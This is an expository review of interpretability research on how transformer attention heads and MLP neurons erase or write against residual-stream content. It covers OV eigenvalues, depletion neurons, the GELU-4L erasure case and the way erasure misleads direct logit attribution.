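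Dovonon and colleagues show that, in a simplified transformer with fixed attention and no normalisation or MLPs, the eigenvalues of the whole update are 1 + λ(weights) × λ(attention), where λ(attention) is an eigenvalue of the matrix of attention weights between all tokens. In a language model that can't attend to later tokens, every entry on one side of this matrix's diagonal is zero, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. These are the own-position attention weights, so the expression becomes the formula for own-position attention, 1 + *a*λ.

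Dovonon and colleagues then forced the eigenvalues of the weights to lie between −1 and 0 during training. In an image model trained on a small dataset, this reduced oversmoothing by all three measures. In a model trained on a larger image dataset, it had little effect on two of the measures, and in a small text model it mainly affected one. Reduced oversmoothing is therefore a possible reason for negative eigenvalues to arise in training, and it is unrelated to how full the stream is. The evidence for it is weaker in text than in images.

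A token's attention to itself is just as ambiguous. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to do. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) analyses two ways of handling this. Every token can attend to the first token, whose value vector is zero in the analysis, or each token can attend to itself. Elhage and colleagues also observed heads that attend by default to certain tokens with small value vectors, and they recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector to see how much information the head moves.

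Models depend on what attention heads read from the current token's own position. In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) removed the component of the attention output along the current token's own value vector in two Qwen3 models. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 8 to 10 points. When they removed only the part of that component that came from other tokens, accuracy fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model and hardly at all in the larger one.

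He and colleagues interpret the token's message to itself as carrying its identity, which is nearly the opposite of erasure. But the drop in accuracy doesn't settle this, since a model that relied on heads to clear its residual stream would also suffer from the edit. *Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) describes a design that removes everything along the token's own value vector during training as well, on the hypothesis that the residual connection and the MLP make up for the loss. Heads in such a model can't erase by rereading their own position. If its neurons erased more than those of an ordinary model, that would suggest that ordinary heads do some of the erasing.

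### No census of the signature

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of heads that have large negative OV eigenvalues and also attend strongly to their own position. The main evidence about eigenvalues is still the 2021 footnote.

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLPs had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to copy. They calculated these eigenvalues for a larger matrix, which maps input tokens through the head to output scores. A negative eigenvalue of that matrix would mean that a set of tokens lowers its own scores, which isn't the same as cancelling content in the residual stream.

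Two recent eigenvalue surveys cover many more heads but concentrate on the query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examines fourteen language models and finds equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of these matrices. It shows that this balance follows from how attention heads are built and doesn't require training. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) covers models from GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, to Llama 3 8B, with 1,024, and uses OV copying only as a control.

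*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) is the closest thing to a survey of both halves of the signature, though it is mostly about images. It examines the weights of vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. The product of the value and output matrices tended to have a noticeably negative diagonal. The sum of a matrix's diagonal equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues were negative on average. The attention maps, especially in early layers, were also fairly close to the identity, so each patch attended largely to itself.

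This looks like the signature, but Trockman and Kolter judged the pattern from pictures of the matrices and did not count how many heads show it. In GPT-2 the pattern was less clear, and the diagonal was often positive. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that erasing heads are common in language models.

A uniformly negative diagonal does not erase selectively either. Trockman and Kolter initialized models with a value-output product of about −0.4 times the identity, plus random noise. If each patch attends only to itself and *s* is 1, this shrinks every direction in the stream to about 60% of its size, which makes old content smaller relative to later writes without clearing any particular item.

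The negative sign did help with training. With it, a small vision model reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 89.7% when the sign was positive. Scaling down the stream directly, without the negative diagonal, gave only 88.7%, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Trockman and Kolter suggest that subtraction helps a model detect edges by contrasting neighbouring patches. Edge detection would be useful in a stream of any width.

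In language models the same starting weights have helped much less. Trockman and Kolter reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.87 to 28.21 on a medium-sized collection of Wikipedia articles. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that even the best of several strengths tried for the diagonals gave only a marginal improvement in a model with 400 million parameters.

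Measurements of activations don't yet show whether layers erase what is in the stream, either. He et al. split each layer's update into a part parallel to the incoming stream and a part perpendicular to it. The updated stream is then (1 + α) times the old one plus something new. A negative α would mean that the layer shrinks the stream, but the ratio they report uses only the size of α, so it doesn't distinguish erasing from reinforcing.

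Even with its sign, α would be a poor detector of selective erasure. Suppose a stream holds 3 along one direction and 1 along each of 100 others, and a head completely erases the 3. The head's write has a dot product of −9 with the stream, whose squared length is 109, so α is only about −0.08.

A proper census would combine analysis of the weights with measurements on text. For each head, researchers could fold in the normalisation weights, find the eigenvalues and compare them with those of random matrices. They could then record *a*, *s* and the actual content along each eigenvector over many tokens. They would have to exclude the first token of each text because it can attend only to itself, which makes *a* equal to 1 for every head.

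They would also have to add up the effects of heads in the same layer. If six heads share an eigenvector and *a*λ/*s* is −0.15 for each, each head removes only 15% by itself, but together they leave only 10%. In GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model, Janiak and colleagues found six heads in one layer that together erase the output of a single earlier head.

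## Neurons that write against what they read

Neurons are easier to survey than heads because one number, the cosine between a neuron's read and write directions, is enough to tell whether it writes against what it reads. Since the 2021 footnote, researchers have computed this cosine for every neuron in fifteen language models, and one group has instead checked what a neuron writes when a particular token appears.

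### What the cosine measures

An ordinary neuron changes the residual stream *h* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + σ(*r* · *x* + *b*) *w*

Here *x* is the normalized copy of the stream, *r* and *w* are the vectors of the neuron's input and output weights, *b* is a fixed number called the bias, and σ is the activation function. The input-output cosine is *r* · *w* divided by the product of the lengths of *r* and *w*.

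If the cosine is −0.8 and the neuron writes a vector of length 1, that vector has a component of −0.8 along the read direction and 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So 64% of its squared length is opposite to the read direction and 36% is at right angles to it. The opposing share falls to 25% at a cosine of −0.5 and 1% at −0.1.

A cosine of −0.8 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, that is about 0.036, so −0.8 is 22 standard deviations from the average. Trained neurons may read and write mostly within a smaller part of the stream, which would raise the standard deviation, but even with 100 dimensions it would be only 0.1.

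Like a head's eigenvalue, the cosine alone doesn't show how much a neuron removes. If the bias is 0 and the activation function passes the input through unchanged, the formula for heads applies with *r* · *w* in place of the attention weight times the eigenvalue. The amount removed therefore depends on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle between them.

### Neurons that are almost always active

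*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares the cosine between each neuron's read and write directions with how often the neuron is active (has an activation above zero). The comparison covers versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, as well as Pythia-160M, another small research model. Almost all the very frequently active neurons had nearly opposite read and write directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network's layers.

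A neuron that is always active can erase information in a way that an ordinary on-off neuron can't. Suppose a neuron reads along (1, 0), writes along (−1, 0), has a bias of 5, and has an activation function that passes positive numbers through unchanged. If the stream holds 3 along (1, 0), the neuron computes 8 and subtracts it, which leaves −5. If the stream holds −3, the neuron computes 2 and subtracts it, which also leaves −5. The result no longer depends on the original value, and the MLP layer can cancel the −5 by adding 5 every time.

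With a bias of −2 instead, the same neuron would reduce 3 to 2 and leave −3 unchanged. We would therefore expect a neuron that clears a direction whatever its sign to be active often and have a strongly negative cosine. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this or measure how much of any direction these neurons remove, and they list the relationship between activity and cosine among results they do not fully understand.

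The researchers checked whether the same neurons reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other runs that was active on the same text. The very active neurons mostly had none. Neurons that detect a recognisable property of the text tended to recur, so it is less likely that each of the very active neurons detects such a property.

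The cosines also stayed roughly between −0.8 and 0.8, so even the most opposed neurons put about a third of their squared output perpendicular to the direction they read. A layer can still erase cleanly, because several neurons can cancel one another's perpendicular output. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and two neurons both read along (1, 0). One writes (−1.5, 1.125) and the other writes (−1.5, −1.125), each with a cosine of −0.8. Together they add (−3, 0), which leaves (0, 1). Examining the neurons one at a time would show only two imperfect erasers.

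### Neurons that detect a token and write against it

The cosine compares two sets of weights without using any text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) started from text instead, studying OPT, a family of Meta models from 2022 with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative input into exactly 0, so a neuron is either on or off.

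They ran more than 5 million tokens through the models and recorded which tokens activated each neuron. They then looked for token-detecting neurons in the first half of the layers. A neuron qualified if it activated at least 95% of the times one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens, at most five, accounted for at least 95% of its activations. A neuron's tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

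The largest model had more than 35,000 neurons in a single layer but only 5,351 of these detectors in total. Together, the detectors responded to over 10,000 different tokens, and those in each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not.

Voita and colleagues multiplied such a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see how much it directly raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. The "weather" neuron in layer 5 raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. A neuron in layer 10 that detects "school" raises "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers "school".

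Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons wrote against their own triggers in this way. Random output weights would do so about half the time, and with thousands of neurons a difference that large can't be chance. But the 80% figure is based only on signs, so a neuron that barely lowers its trigger's score counts as much as one that lowers it strongly. The figure doesn't measure how much of the token is left after the neuron writes.

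Lowering a token's score at the output is also not quite the same as removing the token from the stream. The two match if the model uses the same vector to embed a token and to score it, as GPT-2 and OPT do. In such models, a neuron that writes against the score of "weather" also writes against the vector that put "weather" into the stream.

These neurons therefore cancel the token's embedding, whereas the 2021 argument was about the accumulated outputs of the layers. Embeddings also vary mostly within a small fraction of the dimensions, so removing them would clear only part of the stream. Still, Voita and colleagues have good evidence that a model can explicitly erase a token's identity, where earlier work had assumed that later writes buried it.

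### Gated neurons

Most recent language models have a different kind of neuron, with three weight vectors instead of two. It reads the stream along a gate vector *g* and an input vector *r*, multiplies the two results, and writes along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* + Swish(*g* · *x*) (*r* · *x*) *w*

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU, defined as Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). It is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to 0 when *z* is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. Some models, such as Google's Gemma, use the similar GELU function instead.

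The sign of the write now depends on both readings. In one example, a neuron writes exactly opposite to *r*, and its gate vector is perpendicular to *r*. All its weight vectors have length 1, and normalisation has no effect.

| Gate reading | Swish of the gate reading | Content along *r* before | Neuron adds | Content afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1.00 | 3 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 1.00 | −3 | +3.00 | 0 |
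| −1.28 | −0.28 | 3 | +0.84 | 3.84 |
| −5 | −0.03 | 3 | +0.10 | 3.10 |

This neuron erases content of either sign when the gate is open, but strengthens the content when the gate reading is slightly negative, even though its cosine is still −1.

If the gate vector also points along *r*, the neuron multiplies the content by roughly itself, so the write grows with the square of what it reads. Content of 1 shrinks to 0.27, but content of 3 flips sign and grows in magnitude to −5.57. Content of −1 also grows in magnitude, to −1.27. A gated neuron that reads the same direction twice can therefore remove the right amount only near one particular value.

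Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted the gated neurons of twelve models by how the output vector relates to the two reading vectors. They count a cosine as different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 in either direction. For the gate vector only the size of the cosine matters, because flipping the signs of both *r* and *w* leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. This gives six classes:

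| Cosine of *r* and *w* | Output also lies along the gate vector | Output does not lie along the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| between −0.5 and 0.5 | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds to the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron reduces that direction. In the conditional versions, the gate vector reads a different direction, which determines whether and how strongly the neuron acts. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that depends on what *r* reads.

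Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is permissive. A neuron just past it sends three quarters of its squared output in other directions. The threshold also excludes neurons whose cosines are far from chance. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a neuron at −0.4 is classed as orthogonal even though its cosine is 25 standard deviations from zero. When they plotted every neuron, they found no cluster at zero, and many of the "orthogonal" neurons belonged to clusters centred slightly above or below it.

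The "conditional" label can also mislead, because two vectors at right angles may still detect the same thing. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses them as its gate and input vectors checks for (1, 1) twice and responds to a narrower range of streams than one that reads a single direction. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and saw it in several neurons they examined by hand.

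### How common depletion is

The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and include versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. In all twelve, the median cosine between *r* and *w* is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers, so most neurons in the last layers write at least slightly against the direction they read.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model from 2024, about 25% of all neurons pass the threshold for writing along a direction they read. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. Across the model, over 80% of the neurons past the threshold are conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they read. The other four classes that write along a read direction, which include both kinds of depletion neurons, together make up less than 5% of the model's neurons. Depletion neurons are more common in some other models,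 and OLMo has a separate cluster of conditional depletion neurons.

Individually, gated neurons reinforce far more often than they erase, but weakly negative cosines can add up across a layer. Suppose a layer has three neurons per dimension, each with read and write vectors of length 1 and a cosine of −0.1 between them, and each neuron multiplies what it reads by 1. The eigenvalues of their combined effect average −0.3, so a direction keeps about 70% of its content on average. If only a tenth of the neurons are active, it keeps 97%.

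This would shrink the whole stream a little, much as Trockman and Kolter's starting weights did, without clearing any particular item. The actual effect also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors and on the gates, which the cosine doesn't measure. So the negative medians indicate that the late layers tend to write against what they read, but not how much they remove.

### A depletion neuron that reinforces

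Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how far a neuron's behaviour can depart from its class. It is neuron 9,634 in layer 31, the model's last, and belongs to the depletion class. Its output weights closely match the direction that raises the score of "again", while its gate and input vectors both point roughly the opposite way, toward "not again".

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool for checking such neurons on text. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens from its training data and recorded the signs of every neuron's two readings. They expected this neuron's readings to usually have the same sign, because its two reading vectors are similar. The neuron would then respond to "not again" by writing "again".

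Instead, on 67.7% of tokens the gate reading was positive and the input reading was negative, which makes their product negative, so the neuron writes against "again". Its strongest activations of this kind tend to come before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". The write opposes what the input vector reads, as the label implies, but adds to what the gate vector reads, because the two vectors give opposite readings for the same word.

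On another 17.3% of tokens both readings were negative, which means the stream already leaned toward "again". A depletion neuron should reduce that lean, but this one writes more "again", because Swish of a slightly negative number is slightly negative, and multiplying it by the negative input reading gives a positive result. This effect is strongest where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once".

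These activations reach at most 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 when the gate is open. A researcher who looked only at the largest activations would miss these smaller ones, although they are the easiest to interpret.

The negative range of functions like Swish can matter a good deal, though researchers often treat these functions as if they were ReLU, which would make every negative gate reading count as zero. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons, and the model's grammar got markedly worse. Doing the same to random neurons left grammar largely intact. So we can't simply dismiss the behaviour of neuron 31.9634 on those 17.3% of tokens as a rounding effect.

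This is still one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from neurons whose output weights affect a small set of tokens especially clearly, because those are easier to interpret. All their examples are in the last few layers, and they say the results may not carry over to other neurons.

Neuron 29.10900 is a similar example. It is a conditional depletion neuron that raises the score of "these" when the stream contains "today" or "nowadays" but not "these", presumably because "these days" is a common phrase. Judged by its weights, it depletes "not these", but in ordinary terms it is predicting a word. Removing something and supplying what is missing are the same operation arithmetically, so a negative cosine doesn't show which is happening.

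### Early layers or late layers

The surveys' findings seem to conflict on where this kind of neuron occurs. In GPT-2 the nearly opposed neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers, and Voita and colleagues found their token detectors in the first half of OPT. In the gated models, depletion occurs in the late layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal organisation from older ones.

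That may be true, but the surveys measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues described where the very active neurons are, and these are a minority. The figure for gated models is the median over all neurons in a layer, which can be positive even when a few hundred neurons are strongly opposed. Many of the gated models do have some outlying neurons in their middle layers that lean toward depletion.

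The OPT result is even harder to compare. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors only in the first half of the network, so they could not have found any late ones. They also didn't compute input-output cosines, which could be close to zero even for a neuron that writes against the embedding of the token it detects. For example, a neuron could recognise "weather" from something an earlier layer wrote, rather than from the embedding of "weather", and then write against that embedding.

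GPT-2 also has something like late depletion. Gurnee and colleagues found many "suppression neurons" near the end of the network, which lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years or opening brackets. They identified these neurons by their output weights alone, but the neurons activated far more often when the next token was one they suppress. The residual stream probably already favored those tokens, in which case the neurons were writing against what it contained.

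In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input-output cosine and how often its gate reading is positive. Neurons whose gates are nearly always open therefore tend to write against what they read, much like the very active neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia. An open gate also lets a neuron remove content of either sign, as a large bias does for an ordinary neuron. This similarity is better evidence that the two kinds of model share a mechanism than the layer counts are that they differ, although both results are correlations.

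Researchers could settle much of this by computing the median cosine in each layer of GPT-2 and OPT, which takes little compute and requires only the published weights. To find out whether gating itself makes the difference, they would have to train two models that differ only in the type of neuron, because GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the newer models in training data, size and normalisation, and any of these might matter. It is also unclear whether late layers still lean toward depletion in the newest models, because the 2025 survey stops at models from 2024 and *GLUScope* can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models.

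In 2025 Gerstner and Schütze suggested that depletion neurons remove attributes that the next prediction doesn't need, and they planned to test this with ablation experiments, switching neurons off and measuring the effect. *GLUScope* doesn't include these experiments, but it cites a 2025 manuscript by the same two researchers about "weakening neurons" with "outsize influence", so they evidently now think such neurons affect the model strongly.

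The result of switching off a whole neuron would be ambiguous, though. With a cosine of −0.8, the model would lose both the erasure and the 36% of the squared output that the neuron writes in other directions, and either loss could make its predictions worse. A more precise experiment would delete only the part of the write that lies along the read direction.

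## Tracing what is written and erased in small models

A component's weights show what it could erase, but researchers have to run the model on text and follow one component's output through the later layers to see what actually disappears. Janiak and colleagues did this for GELU-4L, a small language model. They posted the results on the Alignment Forum in August 2023 and published a shorter version at a workshop in 2024.

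GELU-4L has four layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 2 is the third layer.

### One head's output disappears

The researchers took 300 random samples of the model's training text and looked at 1,024 token positions in each. For every head and MLP layer, they measured how much of its output was still in the stream at each later point, using the projection ratio:

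PR(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖²

As before, *b* is the original write, ‖*b*‖ is its length and *a* is the later stream. Suppose a head writes *b* = (3, 1), whose squared length is 10, into a stream that holds (−1, 3). The stream becomes (2, 4), and the ratio is (6 + 4)/10 = 1. If later heads then add (−3, 0), the stream becomes (−1, 4) and the ratio falls to (−3 + 4)/10 = 0.1.

The same formula, with a later component's output in place of the stream, gives that component's share in the erasure. For (−3, 0) the ratio is −9/10, so these heads removed 90% of the write. The shares of several heads add up.

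The example also shows a weakness of the measure. By this measure, only a tenth of the write remains, but its second coordinate is unchanged, so a later component that reads only that coordinate gets the same value as before.

In GELU-4L, the clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Before this head writes, the projection ratio of its output is close to 0. Afterwards it is about 1, but not exactly 1 because other heads in the layer write vectors that partly overlap with L0H2's. The ratio stays near 1 through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1, then drops to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 write.

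Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the measurements runs from 70.0% to 112.8%, so in at least a quarter of cases the heads more than cancel L0H2's output and push the stream slightly the other way. Janiak and colleagues believe this variation comes mostly from a token's position in the text and little from the text itself.

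### Hiding the output from the erasers

A head that always writes the same vector could produce these numbers by coincidence. To rule this out, the researchers removed L0H2's output from the input to the layer 2 heads and checked whether those heads still wrote in the opposite direction to it.

The researchers subtracted L0H2's output only from the input that the erasing heads use to compute their values, and left it in the residual stream. Values determine what a head copies but not where it attends, so the heads attended to the same tokens as before.

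When L0H2's output was hidden in this way, 0.91 of it remained after the layer 2 attention heads, compared with 0.12 normally. The projection ratios of all six heads also moved close to zero. Janiak and colleagues conclude that around 85% of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote. The rest could come from fixed terms in the heads' weights, or from components between L0H2 and layer 2 that had read L0H2's output and written something similar.

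This is good evidence of erasure in the proper sense, because the amount the heads remove depends on the amount present. It also measures how much of a particular write is gone, which the surveys of neurons do not.

The study doesn't test the signature that Elhage and colleagues described, though. Janiak and colleagues deliberately examined activations instead of weights and didn't report the eigenvalues of the six heads or how much those heads attend to their own position.

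Their formula suggests that own-position attention may not even be necessary here. If *o*ᵢ is what L0H2 wrote at position *i*, then the part of an erasing head's output at position *j* that comes from L0H2 is:

(Σᵢ *A*ⱼᵢ LN(*o*ᵢ)) *W*

*A*ⱼᵢ is the attention from position *j* to position *i*, LN is layer normalisation, and *W* is the head's OV matrix. The sum runs over every position the head attends to. If L0H2 writes the same vector *o* at every position, the expression becomes LN(*o*)*W*, because the attention weights add up to 1. The head then subtracts the same amount wherever it attends.

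L0H2's output seems to vary with position, but if it varies slowly, a head that attends to the previous few tokens could erase it almost as well as a head that attends to its own position. A census limited to heads of the second kind might miss the first.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the usual name for splitting a token's score into each component's direct contribution. A "logit" is the score before the model turns it into a probability. The method applies the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to one component's output, ignoring anything later components do with that output.

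Researchers often apply it to the difference between two tokens' scores. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the unembedding directions of "bottom" and "top", and *s* is the scale of the final normalisation. A component that wrote *b* then contributes

*b* · (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / *s*

to the lead of "bottom" over "top". The contributions of all components do add up to the model's actual preference, apart from constant terms, so the arithmetic is sound. The mistake is to read one term as that component's influence on the answer.

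Suppose an early head contributes +0.5 to the lead of "bottom" and later heads erase 90% of what it wrote, contributing −0.45. Direct logit attribution then shows a large positive contribution from the early head and a large negative one from the later heads. Together they change the score by only 0.05, and both may be unrelated to the choice.

Janiak and colleagues checked for this cancellation in 30 text samples, using the model's top two predictions at each position. They compared how much L0H2 appeared to contribute to the top prediction's lead over the second with how much the erasing heads contributed, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope was −0.613, so for every point L0H2 seemed to add to the lead, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both.

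The 61% is lower than the 90.7% partly because this calculation leaves out whatever the heads would have written without reading L0H2. The figures also differ because the projection ratio uses the whole of L0H2's output, while direct logit attribution uses only the part along the direction that separates two particular tokens. In the (3, 1) example, if the unembedding directions of the two tokens differ only in the second coordinate, the erasing heads cancel none of the first head's contribution.

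The correlation was only −0.159 when the calculation included everything the six heads write. These heads probably write a good deal to the residual stream besides what erases L0H2's output.

The researchers built four prompts to fool direct logit attribution. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom" with a score 1.07 higher than that of "top", and the method attributes part of this lead to L0H2. Across the four prompts, it attributes 0.25 to 1.0 points of the lead to L0H2, which would make the top prediction 1.28 to 2.7 times more likely relative to the runner-up.

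The researchers then replaced the input to L0H2 with each of 300 samples of unrelated text of the same length. The head's apparent contribution hardly changed. It favors "bottom" over "top" even when the text has nothing to do with cupboards, so L0H2 can't have computed the answer from the prompt. When they repeated the test on the four other heads with the highest apparent contributions to each prompt, those contributions changed a great deal.

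They chose "bottom" and the three other target tokens because their unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output, so most tokens would show a smaller effect. Still, a researcher who studied only the cupboard prompt could not learn this from direct logit attribution alone.

Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, which would average out a constant preference for "bottom". They also recommend activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with one from another run and recompute the later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a similar warning about direct effects. It studies a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, in which some MLP layers partly undo earlier outputs.

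### Whether the six heads free space

The title of the GELU-4L study calls this erasure "memory management". The definition in the study's first version would justify the name, because it includes a step in which the model reuses the cleared direction. After information is written, used and removed, either later components write new information in that direction or the unembedding reads the direction to produce the scores. All versions of the study leave this step for future work.

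The second step is also missing from the evidence. The researchers showed that the six heads remove information, but not that other components use it before it disappears. They say that the function of L0H2 is not totally clear. It resembles a head that carries information about position, but they did not identify which components in layers 0 and 1 read its output.

If L0H2's output is mostly positional, there is also less reason to clear it to save space. The interference in the counting argument is harmful because it is unpredictable. When other features in the stream add 0.3 to a neuron's input on one token and subtract 0.3 on the next, the neuron makes errors. But if L0H2's output adds 0.3 on every token, lowering the neuron's bias by 0.3 cancels it completely. A vector that changes with position is harder to correct for, but it is still much more predictable than one that changes with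 the text.

Training might favor this erasure for at least two other reasons. One is that L0H2's output would distort the predictions if it stayed in the stream. In the cupboard example, a push toward "bottom" on every kind of text would make the model worse at predicting most of it. Removing the push before the unembedding would correct the output, much as in the earlier case of a component that lowers the score of "top".

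This explanation partly overlaps with the 2021 hypothesis, however. The model has far more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so the unembedding may well read every direction to some extent. If so, anything L0H2 writes affects some token's score. In a much wider stream, training could put positional information in directions that the unembedding ignores, so there would be no effect on the scores to remove. The model would therefore be short of directions that the unembedding ignores, which is a narrower kind of crowding than Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

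The other reason, which Dovonon and colleagues studied, is that vectors at different positions become too similar. L0H2 adds much the same vector to a token regardless of the text. If its output also changes slowly from one position to the next, it makes neighbouring tokens more alike, and subtracting it makes them easier to tell apart. Nobody has tested this in GELU-4L.

The researchers already had most of what they needed to compare these explanations. When they hid L0H2's output from the erasing heads, the output stayed in the stream. They reported how much of it stayed, but not whether the model's predictions got worse. If the predictions didn't get worse, the erasure would have no benefit to explain.

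If they did get worse, a more precise test could show why. Researchers could restore L0H2's erased output only where the unembedding reads the stream, and separately only where the later components read it. Damage in the first case would suggest that the erasure corrects the output, while damage in the second would suggest that it prevents interference with later computation. As a control, they could add a vector of the same length in a random direction. They would also have to check whether later components write new content into the directions that the six heads cleared, because interference alone wouldn't show that the model reuses the space.

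The study is also limited in scope. Janiak and colleagues measured every component but describe only one erased head in detail, the one they found most interesting. GELU-4L has 32 heads and four MLP layers, and if the stream were very short of room, we might expect the model to clear many of their outputs. Clearing one head's output frees at most 64 of the 512 dimensions, assuming the usual equal split among the eight heads in each layer, and probably far fewer if the output is mostly positional. The researchers also looked only for erasure that happens on nearly all text, whereas Elhage and colleagues had allowed for deletion that depends on the context. GELU-4L could contain plenty of context-dependent deletion without it showing up in a median over all tokens.

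### Old outputs in sorting models

GELU-4L removes an early output by itself. In the October 2026 sorting experiment, the researchers removed outputs themselves, and their detailed results show how often the models' answers stayed the same.

They trained 40 two-layer models with one attention head per layer, varying the length of the sequences and the range of numbers. They tested the 17 models in which the second attention layer was necessary for sorting. At the end, the stream in such a model is the sum of five vectors: the token's embedding and the outputs of the two attention layers and two MLPs.

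The models' top predictions on 500 random sequences almost never changed when the first attention layer's output was removed after the first MLP had read it. Agreement with the unmodified model was at least 98.5% in all 17 models and averaged 99.9%.

Removing the first MLP's output just before the final prediction left agreement at 91% or higher in 12 models, with an average of 97.6%, but reduced it to between 2% and 47% in the other five. Four of these five had the largest range, 1,024 different numbers, and the fifth had 512.

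*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* describes the 12 models as pipelines in which each early output is "discarded" after use. But the experiment doesn't measure whether any component in the unmodified models cancels the early output.

It does allow an indirect inference, at least about the first attention layer. Suppose this layer writes (3, 0) into a stream that otherwise holds (0, 1), and the first MLP erases it by writing (−3, 0). Subtracting the original (3, 0) after that would leave (−3, 1). A later component that reads the first coordinate would get −3 instead of 0, so some predictions should change. Almost no predictions changed. Either the MLP doesn't erase the old output, or it does and later components barely use that direction, and in both cases clearing it would gain these models very little.

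A related experiment shows how the models can sort without clearing older content from the stream. The researchers gave the second attention layer only the first MLP's output, hiding the token's embedding and the first attention layer's output. In 13 models, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. The researchers had set aside two models, both with the largest range of numbers, because their second attention layer also used other parts of the stream. In the 13, the second attention layer already reads along directions where the older content makes almost no difference. The counting argument left open this alternative to erasure, and training produced it in most of these models.

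These streams each held only five vectors, though, which don't crowd each other the way the outputs of dozens of layers might. The trained models also made almost no errors, so interference did no visible harm that erasing could reduce. Agreement with the original predictions can't show whether removing old content improves a model. The five failures are more informative about larger models because they show how much harm a component could do by clearing an output too early.

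A LessWrong post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, describes a similar result for small transformers that track a coin. The hypothesis was that a narrower stream would make the model drop information about the coin once it no longer mattered for the prediction. Narrowing alone did not do this, probably because attention could still recover the information from the earlier text. In a later experiment with many coins, narrower models tended to lose older information first. This may not be erasure, since a model can also lose information by never copying it forward.

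### The search for similar cases

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the GELU-4L tracing in another model. Janiak and colleagues released their code and suggested starting with early heads that earlier studies had reported to have strong direct effects on the output, in GPT-2 small and in a four-layer model without MLPs. Later heads could be erasing those effects too.

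The closest work to a replication is research on self-repair, in which removing a component harms a model less than its direct contribution would suggest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

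Erasure produces this pattern. If a head adds 0.5 and later components respond by subtracting 0.3, removing the head also stops the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models and traced part of it to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote. The sets differ from prompt to prompt, so these neurons act more selectively than the six heads in GELU-4L, which erase L0H2's output on almost any text.

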